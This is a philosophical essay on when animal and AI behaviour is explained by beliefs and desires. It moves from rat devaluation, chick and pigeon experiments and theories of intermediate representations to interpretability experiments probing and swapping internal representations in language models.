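The experimenter now makes the pellet worthless by pairing it with illness, away from the lever and the chain. If each learner chooses the action with the higher value, the model-free learner still presses the lever, because only another press could change its stored value of 0.94. The model-based learner has stored that the lever leads to a pellet and the chain to sucrose. It has also learned that pellets are now worth nothing, so it calculates 0 for the lever and 0.8 for the chain, and pulls the chain.

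The learners may differ on only one choice. If the model-free learner's first press brings nothing of value, the lever's stored value drops from 0.94 to 0.47. This is less than the chain's 0.75, so the model-free learner pulls the chain next, as the model-based learner does. Someone who missed the first choice might think both learners knew that the pellet had lost its value. Real rats usually take longer to give up an unrewarded action. Experimenters also compare rats that no longer value the food with rats that still like it, and neither group's presses are rewarded during the test.

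Both learners received the same rewards in training, and both preferred the lever before the pellet lost its value. So neither an animal's reward history nor its successful behaviour shows which kind of learner it is. The same is true of a neural network trained by reward, and researchers can apply similar tests to it.

Recruitment fits the model-free learner better than the model-based one. The model-based learner has no fixed link between an indicator and a movement, because an indicator's effect depends on what the learner has stored about outcomes.

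### Wanting sucrose when thirsty

In the late 1980s, Dickinson and G. R. Dawson ran experiments in which they switched rats from hunger to thirst. According to Heyes and Dickinson, the switch changed the rats' trained behaviour only if the rats had previously had a chance to consume the sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without this experience, the rats' actions did not reflect their thirst, even though one would expect a thirsty rat to work harder for a solution it can drink.

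Bernard Balleine found something similar with food in 1992. He trained rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food when they were not hungry, then tested them when they were hungry, without delivering any food. Hunger had no detectable effect on how often they pressed unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

Heyes and Dickinson warn that an experimenter who had run the sucrose experiments only on rats without the tasting experience would have wrongly concluded that the rats' actions were not goal-directed. The switch was meant to change the rats' desire, but it didn't do so by itself.

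The model-based learner shows how this could happen. Suppose it learned while hungry that sucrose is worth 0.8 and a pellet 1. Sucrose is actually worth 1.5 when the learner is thirsty, but until it drinks some in that state, it calculates with the old value and keeps pressing the lever. If it drinks some while thirsty in another cage and updates the value to 1.5, it will pull the chain as soon as it returns, although pulling has never brought it anything while it was thirsty.

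The result counts against Dretske's view that a desire is a receptivity to reward. Consider a thirsty rat that has never drunk sucrose while thirsty:

1. If the rat got sucrose now, the sucrose would presumably strengthen whatever the rat had just done, and do so more because the rat is thirsty.
2. So, on Dretske's definition, thirst has already increased its desire for sucrose.
3. The rat has learned how to get sucrose.
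4. But it doesn't try any harder to get it until it has drunk some while thirsty.

In these experiments, thirst seems to make sucrose more rewarding before it drives the rat to pursue sucrose. This suggests that an increase in receptivity is not itself an increase in desire. The experiments do not show receptivity without any desire, because the rat had enjoyed sucrose while hungry and may already have wanted it to some extent.

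A defender of Dretske might answer that the thirsty rat wants relief from thirst and hasn't yet learned that sucrose solution provides it. A traveller might walk past a juicy fruit for the same reason. This is a plausible explanation of the rat's behaviour, but Dretske's definition still fails. It implies that the rat has a stronger pure desire for sucrose if sucrose would strengthen its behaviour more than before, whatever the rat knows about thirst. Pober's view that desire is a kind of expected reward and Carruthers's view that the animal represents the outcome as pleasant both fit the experiments better, because they allow an animal to be wrong about how rewarding something would be.

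### When approaching the food drives it away

To test the belief, an experimenter can arrange things so that the animal's usual response stops it from getting the reward. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks in a straight runway, starting when they were a few days old. The runway contained a food cup from which they had learned to eat. A device tracked each chick and moved the cup in the same direction as the chick, twice as far for 20 chicks and half as far for the other 20. If a chick at distance d from the cup walks a distance x towards it, its new distance from the cup is:

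- d − x + 2x = d + x, if the cup moves twice as far
- d − x + x/2 = d − x/2, if the cup moves half as far

In the first case, the cup moves away when the chick approaches. The chick can reach the food only by walking away, because the cup then follows and catches up. In the second case, the chick just has to walk further than usual.

For half the chicks in each group, Hershberger moved everything the chick could see along with the cup. For the others, he moved only the cup. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the food. The chicks that had to walk away from the cup succeeded on 22 per cent of trials when their whole surroundings moved and 35 per cent when only the cup did. The chicks that only had to walk further succeeded on 94 and 99 per cent, respectively. When Hershberger turned the device off, all the groups succeeded on at least 96 per cent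 of trials, so the failures did not come from weakness or a lack of interest in the food.

Hershberger concluded that the chick intends to *see* the cup getting closer and that an automatic mechanism moves its legs to bring this about. One might instead conclude that the chicks' approach to food never depended on a belief that approaching would get it. On Hershberger's account, the mechanism normally corrects errors, but in this runway every correction made the error larger. Someone cutting her own hair in a mirror can have much the same trouble even though she understands mirrors and knows exactly what she is trying to do.

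The behaviour of individual chicks also makes the simple conclusion doubtful. When only the cup moved, a piece of glitter tape on the wall marked where the chick and the cup would meet. Nine of the ten chicks in this condition at some point succeeded four times in a row from the furthest starting position. They learned to walk to the tape, turn around and eat. Then they started turning too early, and chased the cup away once they had turned towards it.

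One chick in the harder condition, Chick No. 3, succeeded on all but six of its last sixty trials. It sidestepped with its head up until a piece of tape above the cup was in front of it, then lowered its head to eat. If it looked down too soon, it chased the cup like the others. Several chicks seem to have learned movements that got them the food, but to have been diverted from them by the sight of the cup. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* gives a similar explanation, that the chicks had to overcome a Pavlovian tendency to approach food. A Pavlovian response occurs because a stimulus signals something important, regardless of what the response itself brings about.

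### The pigeon that starts pecking again

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to what Heyes and Dickinson concluded from such failures. They argued that success on about 30 per cent of trials might be enough to maintain a chick's belief that approaching the cup gives it access to food. People keep trying things that work less often than that.

Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a pigeon on an omission schedule, in which the animal gets food only if it does *not* make a certain response. The pigeon had learned that food followed a small visual stimulus, so it pecked at the stimulus. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. At first it pecked on every trial, but the pecking died out because food no longer followed the stimulus. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the stimulus again, so it went back to pecking. It went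 through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief. But the pigeon resumed pecking after exactly those trials on which it had got food by not pecking. It behaved as if only the pairing of the stimulus with food mattered.

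However, the pigeon may have known more than this. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave the same pigeons trials with a red key, where a peck prevented food, and trials with a white key, where food came equally often whether or not they pecked. They found that the pigeons were sensitive to the omission rule, even though it did not stop them from pecking.

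Pigeons also differ in how much they persist. Lesaint and colleagues note that David and Harriet Williams, who first ran the procedure, found substantial pecking in most of their birds, whereas Federico Sanabria and colleagues later found much less with a slightly different procedure. Some pigeons learned to hold back, and some that couldn't stop pecking switched to another lit key, where pecking did no harm.

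To explain these differences, Lesaint and colleagues propose that each pigeon has two learning systems and adds together what they recommend. The model-based system learns that pecking cancels the food. The model-free system attaches value to the lit key because the key has come before food, and this makes pecking it attractive. Let ω be the weight of the model-free system. Suppose that food is worth 1, so that pecking is 1 worse than holding back, and that the key has a learned value of 0.8. Holding back gets no bonus from the key, so it scores 0, and pecking scores:

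(1 − ω) × (−1) + ω × 0.8 = 1.8ω − 1

With these numbers, the pigeon tends to peck if ω is greater than about 0.56 and to hold back if it is smaller. A pigeon could therefore correctly represent what pecking does and still peck. Lesaint and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand and aimed only to reproduce the general pattern of the results. They therefore show only that two competing systems could explain the pigeons' behaviour.

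Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues found that many people also struggle to learn to hold back from acting in order to get a reward. Nobody would infer from this that they have no beliefs about what brings the reward. When an animal fails the test, that is evidence that beliefs do not control the tested response, but the animal may still have beliefs that control its other behavior.

### Are the tests too strict?

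One of Allen and Bekoff's more general objections was that no single experiment can refute a belief attribution, since one can always change some other assumption instead. If a rat keeps pressing for food that has made it ill, perhaps it did not connect the food with the illness. Heyes and Dickinson agree that their tests are not conclusive, and their own sucrose example shows why. But they think people are far too ready to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. People can be tempted to explain even sunflowers turning to the light this way, so scientists need to say when they would give up such an explanation.

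Allen and Bekoff also thought the tests took too little account of how animals evolved and how they live in the wild. A chick would never encounter a looking-glass runway in nature. Heyes and Dickinson answer that this is why such experiments are useful. In natural conditions, they argue, evolution ensures that even automatic behaviour looks sensible, so we can tell whether the animal's own psychology makes its behaviour rational only when the usual connections no longer hold. This seems right in principle, but an animal can also fail an unnatural task for reasons that have little to do with what it believes, such as trouble controlling its legs.

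Their remaining objection was that a belief might show in behaviour that is not a rational means to anything. A person who believes a snake is nearby may sweat, but sweating is not a means of dealing with the snake. Similarly, a predator's search image of its prey might have content without guiding any action that passes the tests. Heyes and Dickinson accept that such effects are possible, but ask how we could distinguish them from the effects of a state with no content, unless the same state also controls some behaviour that its content makes rational.

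This reply is stronger as an argument about belief than about content. On Neander's theory, for example, a frog's visual state can have content whether or not the frog reasons about what to do. But if the state never helps guide action in a way that makes sense given its content and what the frog wants, it is hard to see why we should call it a belief.

Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, suggests that another kind of evidence is whether an animal can tell how things appear from how they are. In an anecdote he gives, low-ranking male vervet monkeys were less aggressive to an infant when they could see its mother watching from behind glass than when a one-way mirror hid her. After a few bad experiences with mothers who had been watching from behind the mirror, males spent more time inspecting it than interacting with the infant. Allen also warns against fixing a definition of mental content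 before doing the experiments, just as early chemists would have been wrong to define gold by its colour and hardness.

Heyes and Dickinson can accept this point about definitions, since they recommend their criterion for its practical value. The monkeys don't seem to be a counterexample to the criterion either. If the males inspected the mirror to find out whether a mother was watching, their behaviour was a means to an end, and one could test whether they stopped inspecting the mirror when it no longer showed whether she was watching.

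### Does the line between habit and goal-directed action hold?

The experiments distinguish two ways of controlling behaviour, but they do not show that each behaviour comes from only one of them. In Lesaint and colleagues' model, every choice depends on both. A rat whose pressing falls by half after devaluation may be acting partly on a desire and partly from habit. If so, beliefs and desires explain its pressing only to some degree.

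Researchers have also had difficulty producing habits in people on demand. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments that failed to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. People may still form habits, but the number of rewards alone does not predict when an action becomes habitual.

Some researchers doubt that goal-directed action and habit are separate kinds of process. *GOALIATH* argues that even Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria carry "unnecessary theoretical overhead". It proposes that people store movements together with their effects, and that a goal is a set of criteria that favours the movements whose effects match it best. Several criteria can compete at once, so an action may serve a person's current aim badly without coming from a separate habit system. This could explain some apparent habits, but it less easily explains why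 the rats that had received 500 rewards kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. The theory would need some other criterion that pressing still satisfied.

Habits also have goals in a sense. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* argues that stimulus-response links exist because they enable an agent to keep getting rewards, so a habitual action happens in order to bring about the reward. This seems fair, but "in order to" describes the link's function here, and the rat itself need not represent the reward.

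An agent may be able to pass the tests without having beliefs. de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associations can replace beliefs and desires in explaining decisions. The thought of a goal can call to mind the action that has brought it about before, or the thought of an action can call to mind its outcome, which the agent then evaluates. They think the second kind of association is particularly important when current needs and desires determine what to do.

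A rat will pass the devaluation test if thinking of pressing makes it think of pellets, because it will press less once pellets disgust it. But this association does not represent pressing as the *cause* of pellets, and it isn't true or false as a belief is. Heyes and Dickinson could reply that an association counts as a belief if it responds to changes in the causal relation as well as a belief would. Otherwise we would need some further reason to credit people with beliefs about the effects of their actions, if their brains turned out to store this information in the same way.

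Passing the tests doesn't require the rat to think about its reasons. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) gives the example of someone who sees that the last bus is about to leave and runs to catch it. She may have no view about whether running will work because she will get there in time or because the driver will see her and wait. Butterfill holds that infants, dogs and rats can act purposively in this way without being aware of reasons as reasons. If only actions the agent could justify counted as goal-directed, much of what people do every day would not qualify.

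It is harder to say how much a creature must represent to have beliefs. The model-based learner in the box passes the devaluation test with four stored entries, two for what its actions lead to and two for what the outcomes are worth. A few lines of computer code could store them. Heyes and Dickinson's criterion specifies what an action must depend on for beliefs and desires to explain it, but four entries do not make a network of beliefs like Fred's.

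## Whether there are states between a reflex and a belief

A learner with four stored entries does more than react to a stimulus, but it is far simpler than Fred. Its states would be hard to classify if every learned state had to be either a belief like Fred's or part of a fixed mapping. Several philosophers have described states in between, and their proposals are easiest to compare when applied to the same animal.

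Imagine a crow that has found a fox's den. When the crow is hungry, it flies to the den to look for scraps. When it has spare food, it hides the food far from the den, because the fox has dug up its stores before. Let D be the crow's state that indicates where the den is. D sometimes leads the crow towards the den and sometimes away from it, so D does not set off one fixed response.

The crow might have learned two separate habits, so that D and hunger together make it approach, while D and spare food together make it keep away. Or it might plan, by representing where the den is and what it wants, then working out what to do. We could not tell which from its behavior so far. But suppose the crow injures a wing and has to sleep on the ground for the first time. If it plans, it will probably sleep well away from the den, whereas if it has only the two habits, nothing connects D with where it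 sleeps.

### Representations that describe and direct

A grocery list can have the direction of fit of a desire, if a shopper uses it to decide what to buy, or of a belief, if it records what somebody has already bought. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) uses this example of Elizabeth Anscombe's to distinguish two kinds of representation. A directive representation, such as a desire, has the function of guiding its user to bring about what it represents. A descriptive representation, such as a belief, can guide its user successfully in the way it was designed to only if what it represents is already the case.

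Millikan thinks some representations both describe a situation and direct behavior. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call, for example, means both "there is food here now" and "come here and eat." The chicks respond directly by coming to eat, presumably without first forming a belief about the food, recalling that they want to eat, and drawing a conclusion.

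The trained rat's state C seems to fit this definition well. It describes the light, or perhaps the availability of food, and it directs the rat to press. This partly answers the objection that nothing in the rat represents pressing. But C doesn't represent pressing as a way of getting food, so it doesn't supply the means-end thought that a belief-desire explanation needs.

Millikan argues that a pushmi-pullyu representation is more primitive than either a belief or a desire, not a combination of the two. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure goal only by combining it with facts, so it needs practical inference to use either. An animal with separate beliefs and desires can store information it has no immediate use for and represent goals it doesn't yet know how to reach. My belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help me stay dry or work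 out whether Susan has returned the one she borrowed.

How an animal uses a representation matters more here than its form. There is evidence that honeybees have an inner map, and that another bee's dance makes them mark the location of nectar on it. Millikan says that if a bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect the nectar, the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu representation.

The crow's D is harder to classify. It cannot direct the crow both to go to the den and to stay away. The crow with two habits might have two pushmi-pullyu representations, one arising from D and hunger and the other from D and spare food. D would be part of both and would direct nothing by itself. But it would not be a belief on Millikan's account either, because this crow never combines D with a represented goal. Hunger may simply switch on one response. So a state between a pushmi-pullyu representation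 and a belief seems possible.

More complex animals also have representations that describe and direct at once. Millikan thinks human intentions are probably an example, because an intention to go out tonight both guides what I do and gives me information about my evening that I can plan around. Fred could have full-fledged beliefs and still have many states of this kind.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the core claims of function-based theories of content like Millikan's imply that all representations are pushmi-pullyu if simple ones are. The category would then not help distinguish the hen's call from a belief. However, whichever theory of content is right, we could still distinguish states that lead directly to an action from states that do so only together with a separate goal.

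### Representations tied to no particular action

The philosopher Kim Sterelny proposed a different series of intermediate states in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) explains and partly criticises his proposal. The series begins with detection systems, which produce one specific response to one specific signal. For example, a cockroach runs when it registers a gust of air. Ants remove dead nestmates in response to oleic acid, which decaying bodies give off. *What Behaviour is About* (Chappell, 2005) notes that they will also drag away a live ant daubed with the acid, however much it struggles.

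Detection systems are cheap and work well where the signals are reliable. They are also easy to exploit. Some predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that come. Sterelny argues that natural selection will favour two improvements where they are worth their cost:

- *Robust tracking* uses several signals to detect one condition. Reed warblers decide whether an egg is a cuckoo's by its size, colour and shape, by when it appeared, and by whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest.
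- *Response breadth* allows one detected condition to lead to different behaviours. An animal that notices a predator may flee, approach it, or carry on with more caution, perhaps depending on its own condition.

An animal with both can have what Sterelny calls decoupled representations, which track some part of the world but do not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. He regards them as belief-like.

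Sterelny's account is almost the reverse of Dretske's. For Dretske, the internal state C becomes a belief by gaining control over a movement, whereas a decoupled representation has no movement of its own to control. Sterelny suggests that simple associative learning can produce detection systems, so he would probably say the rat has learned one.

The crow's D has response breadth, and the crow may track the den robustly if it can recognise the den by the hole, by fresh earth, or by the fox's comings and goings. But it is unclear whether two uses are enough to make D decoupled. In the crow with two habits, one could say that D's function is to control two particular behaviours, which makes it doubly coupled. The case of the injured wing helps to decide this, because if D can affect where the crow sleeps without training, its function is no longer just to control the two behaviours the crow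 has learned.

Sterelny does not think that desires evolved for similar reasons. False signals between the parts of an animal's body would benefit none of them, so signals such as thirst should be fairly reliable. A fixed ranking of drives, such as escaping danger before eating, could then settle most conflicts without the animal representing any goal. On this view, an animal could have belief-like states without having desires, so D might be decoupled even if the crow's hunger is only a drive.

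Spurrett raises two objections. First, internal signals are less reliable than Sterelny assumes. For example, artificial sweeteners can set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Second, even perfect information about a need may not settle how to meet it. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others, or move somewhere warmer, and each option has its own risks and disadvantages. Spurrett concludes that animals have a use for a flexible way of comparing options by how rewarding they are, and that this is closer to the core of our idea of desire than reasoning about means and ends is.

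Spurrett's objections make it doubtful that a fixed ranking of drives is enough, but the proposed replacement is too weak for our purposes. A model-free learner also compares its options by how rewarding they have been, yet it keeps pressing the lever after the pellet has become worthless. Its priorities do not depend on what it now wants to obtain. Ward (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a directive state to help bring about an outcome in a way that can be separated from any particular behaviour. The crow's hunger would meet this standard if it helped the crow get food by different means as conditions changed, but not if it only triggered the flight to the den.

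### Bennett's unification test

Millikan and Sterelny both distinguish states by what they do inside the animal. Bennett's test begins with the animal's behaviour. In Bennett's view, we may explain a class of an animal's actions by its beliefs and desires only if two conditions hold:

1. A single account of the animal's thoughts and goals covers all of them: on each occasion, it acted because it thought that this was the way to get a certain kind of thing.
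2. No one mechanistic generalisation covers them all.

A mechanistic generalisation links one kind of sensory stimulus with one kind of movement. Bennett thinks that if we found a simple mechanism linking the position of a fly to the movement of a chameleon's tongue, most of us would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop saying that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks that flicking out its tongue is how to get it. The case is different for an animal that gets food by digging, climbing, chasing or keeping still, in response to all sorts of sights, sounds and smells. On each of these occasions the animal had evidence that some movement would get it food, and we cannot describe what the occasions have in common in simpler terms.

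The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's account, a creature with only one way of catching flies would have no beliefs or desires about them. Bennett replies that the creature could still have them if it recognised its opportunities by many different signs. If it has only one sign and one movement, he sees little reason to credit it with thoughts. Bennett seems right about what would justify attributing thoughts to a creature, but a creature might have a thought that it never got the chance to show in more than one way.

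The crow does rather poorly on this test if we consider only its two uses of D, because two mechanisms, one for scraps and one for stores, explain everything it does. Bennett treats this as a matter of degree and would presumably put the crow near the bottom of the scale. The crow would do much better if it also found food in dozens of other ways, but this would be evidence about its desire for food. It would not show that the crow uses the same information about the den for both scraps and stores.

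Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, comes closer to this second issue by asking when we could say that an animal calls because it wants its companions to *believe* something, not merely to behave in a certain way. His example is an imaginary object, a Quark, which these animals can eat, shelter under, or use to crack coconuts. If a call makes each animal do whatever suits its needs when a Quark is nearby, the list of their responses is very long. It is simpler to say that they behave appropriately to there being a Quark nearby, and that the caller wants them to believe this. The uses must not all serve one further result, because the caller might then want only that result. With two uses, as in the crow, the list is so short that mentioning a belief simplifies the description very little.

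Bennett raises a remaining problem but does not try to solve it. Suppose an animal passes the test, but its brain turns out to contain thousands of separate mechanisms, each handling one combination of input and output, so that no single item in the brain corresponds to the belief. Does the animal still have the belief? Bennett is sometimes inclined to answer "Why not?", but at other times he writes as if the animal must have something inside it that unites the occasions.

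Some versions of this question have observable consequences. Suppose the fox moves, and the crow, while hungry, finds the old den empty and the new one occupied. If one state guides both behaviours, the crow should also change where it hides its food. If each behaviour has its own state, the crow may still avoid the old den when hiding food and bury it beside the new one.

### Dennett and the missing further fact

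If we knew how a crow would behave in every possible situation, would there be a further fact about whether it had beliefs? Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two opinions on this. Realists think having a belief is like being infected with a virus, an internal matter that observers can guess rightly or wrongly. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent. Dennett is closer to the interpretationists. When we explain something by its beliefs and desires, we take what he calls the intentional stance towards it. We treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, a thing has beliefs if its behaviour fits this pattern well enough, whatever the mechanism inside it.

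One of Dennett's examples is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Some Panamanian coins have the same size, weight and metal, so inserting one would put the machine in the same state as a quarter does. Whether the machine has then mistaken the coin for a quarter or correctly detected a Panamanian coin depends only on what people are using the machine for. Most philosophers accept this about drinks machines, and Dennett thinks much the same is true of people.

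On this view, we can ask how much we gain by treating the crow as a believer, but it is a mistake to look for the exact point at which D becomes a belief. We gain almost nothing with the crow that has two habits, because two rules predict its behaviour just as well. We gain a great deal with the crow that plans, including the prediction about where it will sleep.

Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, objects that this leaves our predictions without support. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, and the ink marks there match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You have no reason to expect the marks on the rest of the sheet to match other parts of the city unless you think somebody drew them as a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give us no reason to expect more unless we think natural selection or learning has made the animal behave sensibly in general.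 The pattern also doesn't explain the behaviour. If every boy in a room was born on a weekday, we can infer that Johnny, one of them, was too, but we haven't learned why.

This is a strong objection to relying on the pattern of behaviour alone. It supports Dretske in one respect, because it makes a system's history part of the explanation of its behaviour. But it also shows that his examples justify little, because the rat's training selected one connection between C and pressing and so gives us no reason to expect C to guide anything else sensibly.

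### A different notion for animals

The proposals so far use human belief as the standard for judging the crow. Lockery and Stich think this causes much of the trouble. There may be several kinds of mental representation that explain behaviour in different ways, but philosophers tend to assume that there is only one, that conscious human thought is the best example of it, and that animals have simpler versions. Lockery and Stich therefore recommend keeping Dretske's notion of representation to explain what animals do, even if it is a poor model of human belief.

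They do not define this notion precisely, but it underlies the explanations they call quasi-intentional, which cite an animal's history of learning. Whether or not either crow has beliefs, such an explanation could account for why one visits the den and its sister, who has never found scraps there, does not. Bennett similarly treats belief as one species of a wider genus, which he calls registration, and desire as one species of goal. He thinks understanding each genus is more important than saying what distinguishes the species.

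This is a sensible way to study animals. The history of scraps explains one use of D, and the history of lost stores explains the other. But these histories don't show whether the crow could use D for a third purpose, which is the most interesting question about the crow. If it could, we would need to say more about D than that it indicates the den and has come to control two behaviours.

### Difference of degree or of kind

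Dretske thinks people differ from rats mainly in having many more such states, in much richer networks. His critics think a proto-belief lacks something that a belief must have. Training the crow further could provide evidence for either side. Suppose it learned to use D for a third purpose, then a fourth and a fifth, and each new use took less training than the one before, until a new use took none. That would support Dretske, because more of the same kind of learning would have turned habits into something like planning. If the twentieth use took as much training as the second, his critics would have the better case.

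The difference would be large in practice, as it was for thoughts with parts. A crow that could combine any place with any need would not have to learn separately how a new need applied to each place it knew.

Part of the dispute may also be about words. Hurley argues that people who deny that animals act for reasons of their own confuse a thinner sense of having reasons with a richer one. The thinner sense requires that a given perception does not always produce the same response, and that it explains the animal's action only in combination with the animal's intentions. The crow that plans would qualify, even if it could draw very few inferences. But Dretske's simplest case, the rat with a single response to a single light, would not.

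Having more indicators would not by itself produce an inferential role, but having more connections between them could. Switches can add numbers if some of them control others, but not if each only works its own lamp. Likewise, a thousand indicators that each caused only their own movement would have no more inferential role than C has. If some of those states began to change others, as when seeing cubs makes the crow expect the fox to stay near the den, they would have a small inferential role, which could then grow by degrees. Dretske can fairly say that a belief needs no special ingredient. But C does not have even a small inferential role, because as Dretske describes it, C affects only a paw, while Fred's beliefs affect one another.

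Whether a system has desires separate from its beliefs depends even less on its size. A model-free learner could store a value for each of a million actions without representing any outcome whose value it could reconsider. The model-based learner needs only four entries to have the beginnings of a division between belief and desire, although very little follows from what it represents.

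## Whether trained networks use their representations as beliefs

A language model computes thousands of numbers at every step as it processes text. Researchers can train a much smaller program, called a probe, to answer a question from some of these numbers, such as whether a sentence in the text is true. The probe doesn't see the text itself. If it succeeds, the numbers carry that information, but the model may never use it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use her bones to find out how old she is.

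Even Dretske's account requires an indicator to gain control over behaviour before it counts as a belief, so a fact that only the probe uses is not one of the network's beliefs. We therefore have to ask how the network's representations affect its behaviour.

### What would count as a belief in a network

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for a belief-like representation in a large language model. Such a representation would distinguish claims the network treats as true from claims it treats as false, and would help determine what the network writes.

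- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly right about things the network should have been able to learn.
- *Coherence*: the marks are consistent with one another, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations of claims. A network that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- *Uniformity*: the network marks truth in the same way across different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
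- *Use*: the network tends to rely on the marks in producing its output, in a role appropriate for belief.

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy raises the same problem as the light and the switches in the rat example. Researchers can only test a probe on claims they already know to be true or false, and such claims also tend to be easy to verify online and widely accepted, so the probe might be tracking either of those properties instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes trained earlier by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell were tracking something other than truth. The probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their training data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per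 cent, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

Coherence and uniformity come closest to the requirements of inferential role and combinatorial structure, but they are weaker. A well-edited encyclopedia is coherent without inferring anything, and a network's marks could be coherent in the same way. There is also some evidence against uniformity, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases where the pattern separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings.

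A probe may read information from a network that the network does not use, and the standard of use addresses this gap. Researchers can test whether a representation meets the standard by changing it and checking whether the output changes as the representation's content would lead us to expect. None of the four standards requires a desire, so a network could meet them all and still lack the desires that a belief-desire explanation needs. Herrmann and Levinstein think that true beliefs could explain a network's success at its tasks even if the network wants nothing.

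In Dretske's rat, state C represents the light just by occurring, without a separate mark for truth. Networks may likewise use representations of particular things without marking whole claims as true, and most of the clearest experiments are about such representations.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

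Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the middle step. Single units in a network typically respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features" that often respond to a single recognisable concept. They traced which features promoted which others. Features for Dallas promoted features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin".

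They checked this in the original network. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features that promote naming a capital but had little effect on the Texas features. They then replaced the pattern for Texas with the pattern for California, taken from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

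Unlike C as Dretske describes it, the Texas state has no fixed response, because its effect depends on what else the network represents. It also worked in a combination that ordinary text would hardly ever produce, in which a sentence about Dallas led to a representation of California.

However, the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model used both methods at once. Their technique gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they present their published cases as selected successes. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) write such problems as *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* takes Dallas to Texas and *g* takes Texas to Austin. They leave open whether models that solve such problems do so by composing the two functions.

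### One representation with many uses

A larger set of experiments began from a comparison with human consciousness. As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, the brain adjusts our posture and breathing without our noticing, whereas we can describe a plan to go shopping and reason about it. According to global workspace theory, we can describe and reason about information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once.

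Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with representations that the model was in a position to put into words. Let *h* be the activity at some layer and *h*_final the activity at the last layer. They calculated how a small change in the first affects the second, and averaged the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

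J = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Combining J with the network's output step gives a direction of activity for each word in its vocabulary. Activity along that direction generally makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later. The averaging matters because a pattern might lead to a word in one sentence without representing it in general. The researchers could then swap the activity along two of these directions and leave everything else unchanged.

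Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced its internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6, although neither word appeared in the text or the answer. Across 50 such problems, swapping the middle step made the corresponding new answer the most likely one in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer itself. This suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has computed the answer, and that the effect doesn't come from the spider pattern containing part of the answer "8".

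The researchers also tested whether one representation could serve several purposes. They replaced the representation of France with that of China in the same way in texts that asked for the capital, the main language or the continent, and the model answered each question as if it were about China. They tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Country swaps worked best, and number-word swaps worked poorly. Many of the failures occurred where the original representation was only weakly present along the direction the researchers changed.

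Forty per cent is far from reliable, but the successes are what we would expect from a crow that could use its knowledge of the fox's den for a new purpose. The same state contributes to several conclusions, and each conclusion makes sense given the state's content.

These experiments also measured how much the model uses the information that a probe can read. The researchers built probes for the unspoken middle steps by another method and split each probe into a part made of reportable directions and a remainder. The reportable part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the reportable representation of the middle step fixed, the answer changed as intended in 6 per cent of trials. Most of what the probe read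 apparently played little part in the model's reasoning about the problem.

### Networks and subdoxastic states

Stich held that beliefs differ from subdoxastic states in that we can report them and they can combine with almost any other belief. Gurnee and colleagues selected representations only for reportability and found that they also had much of this ability to combine.

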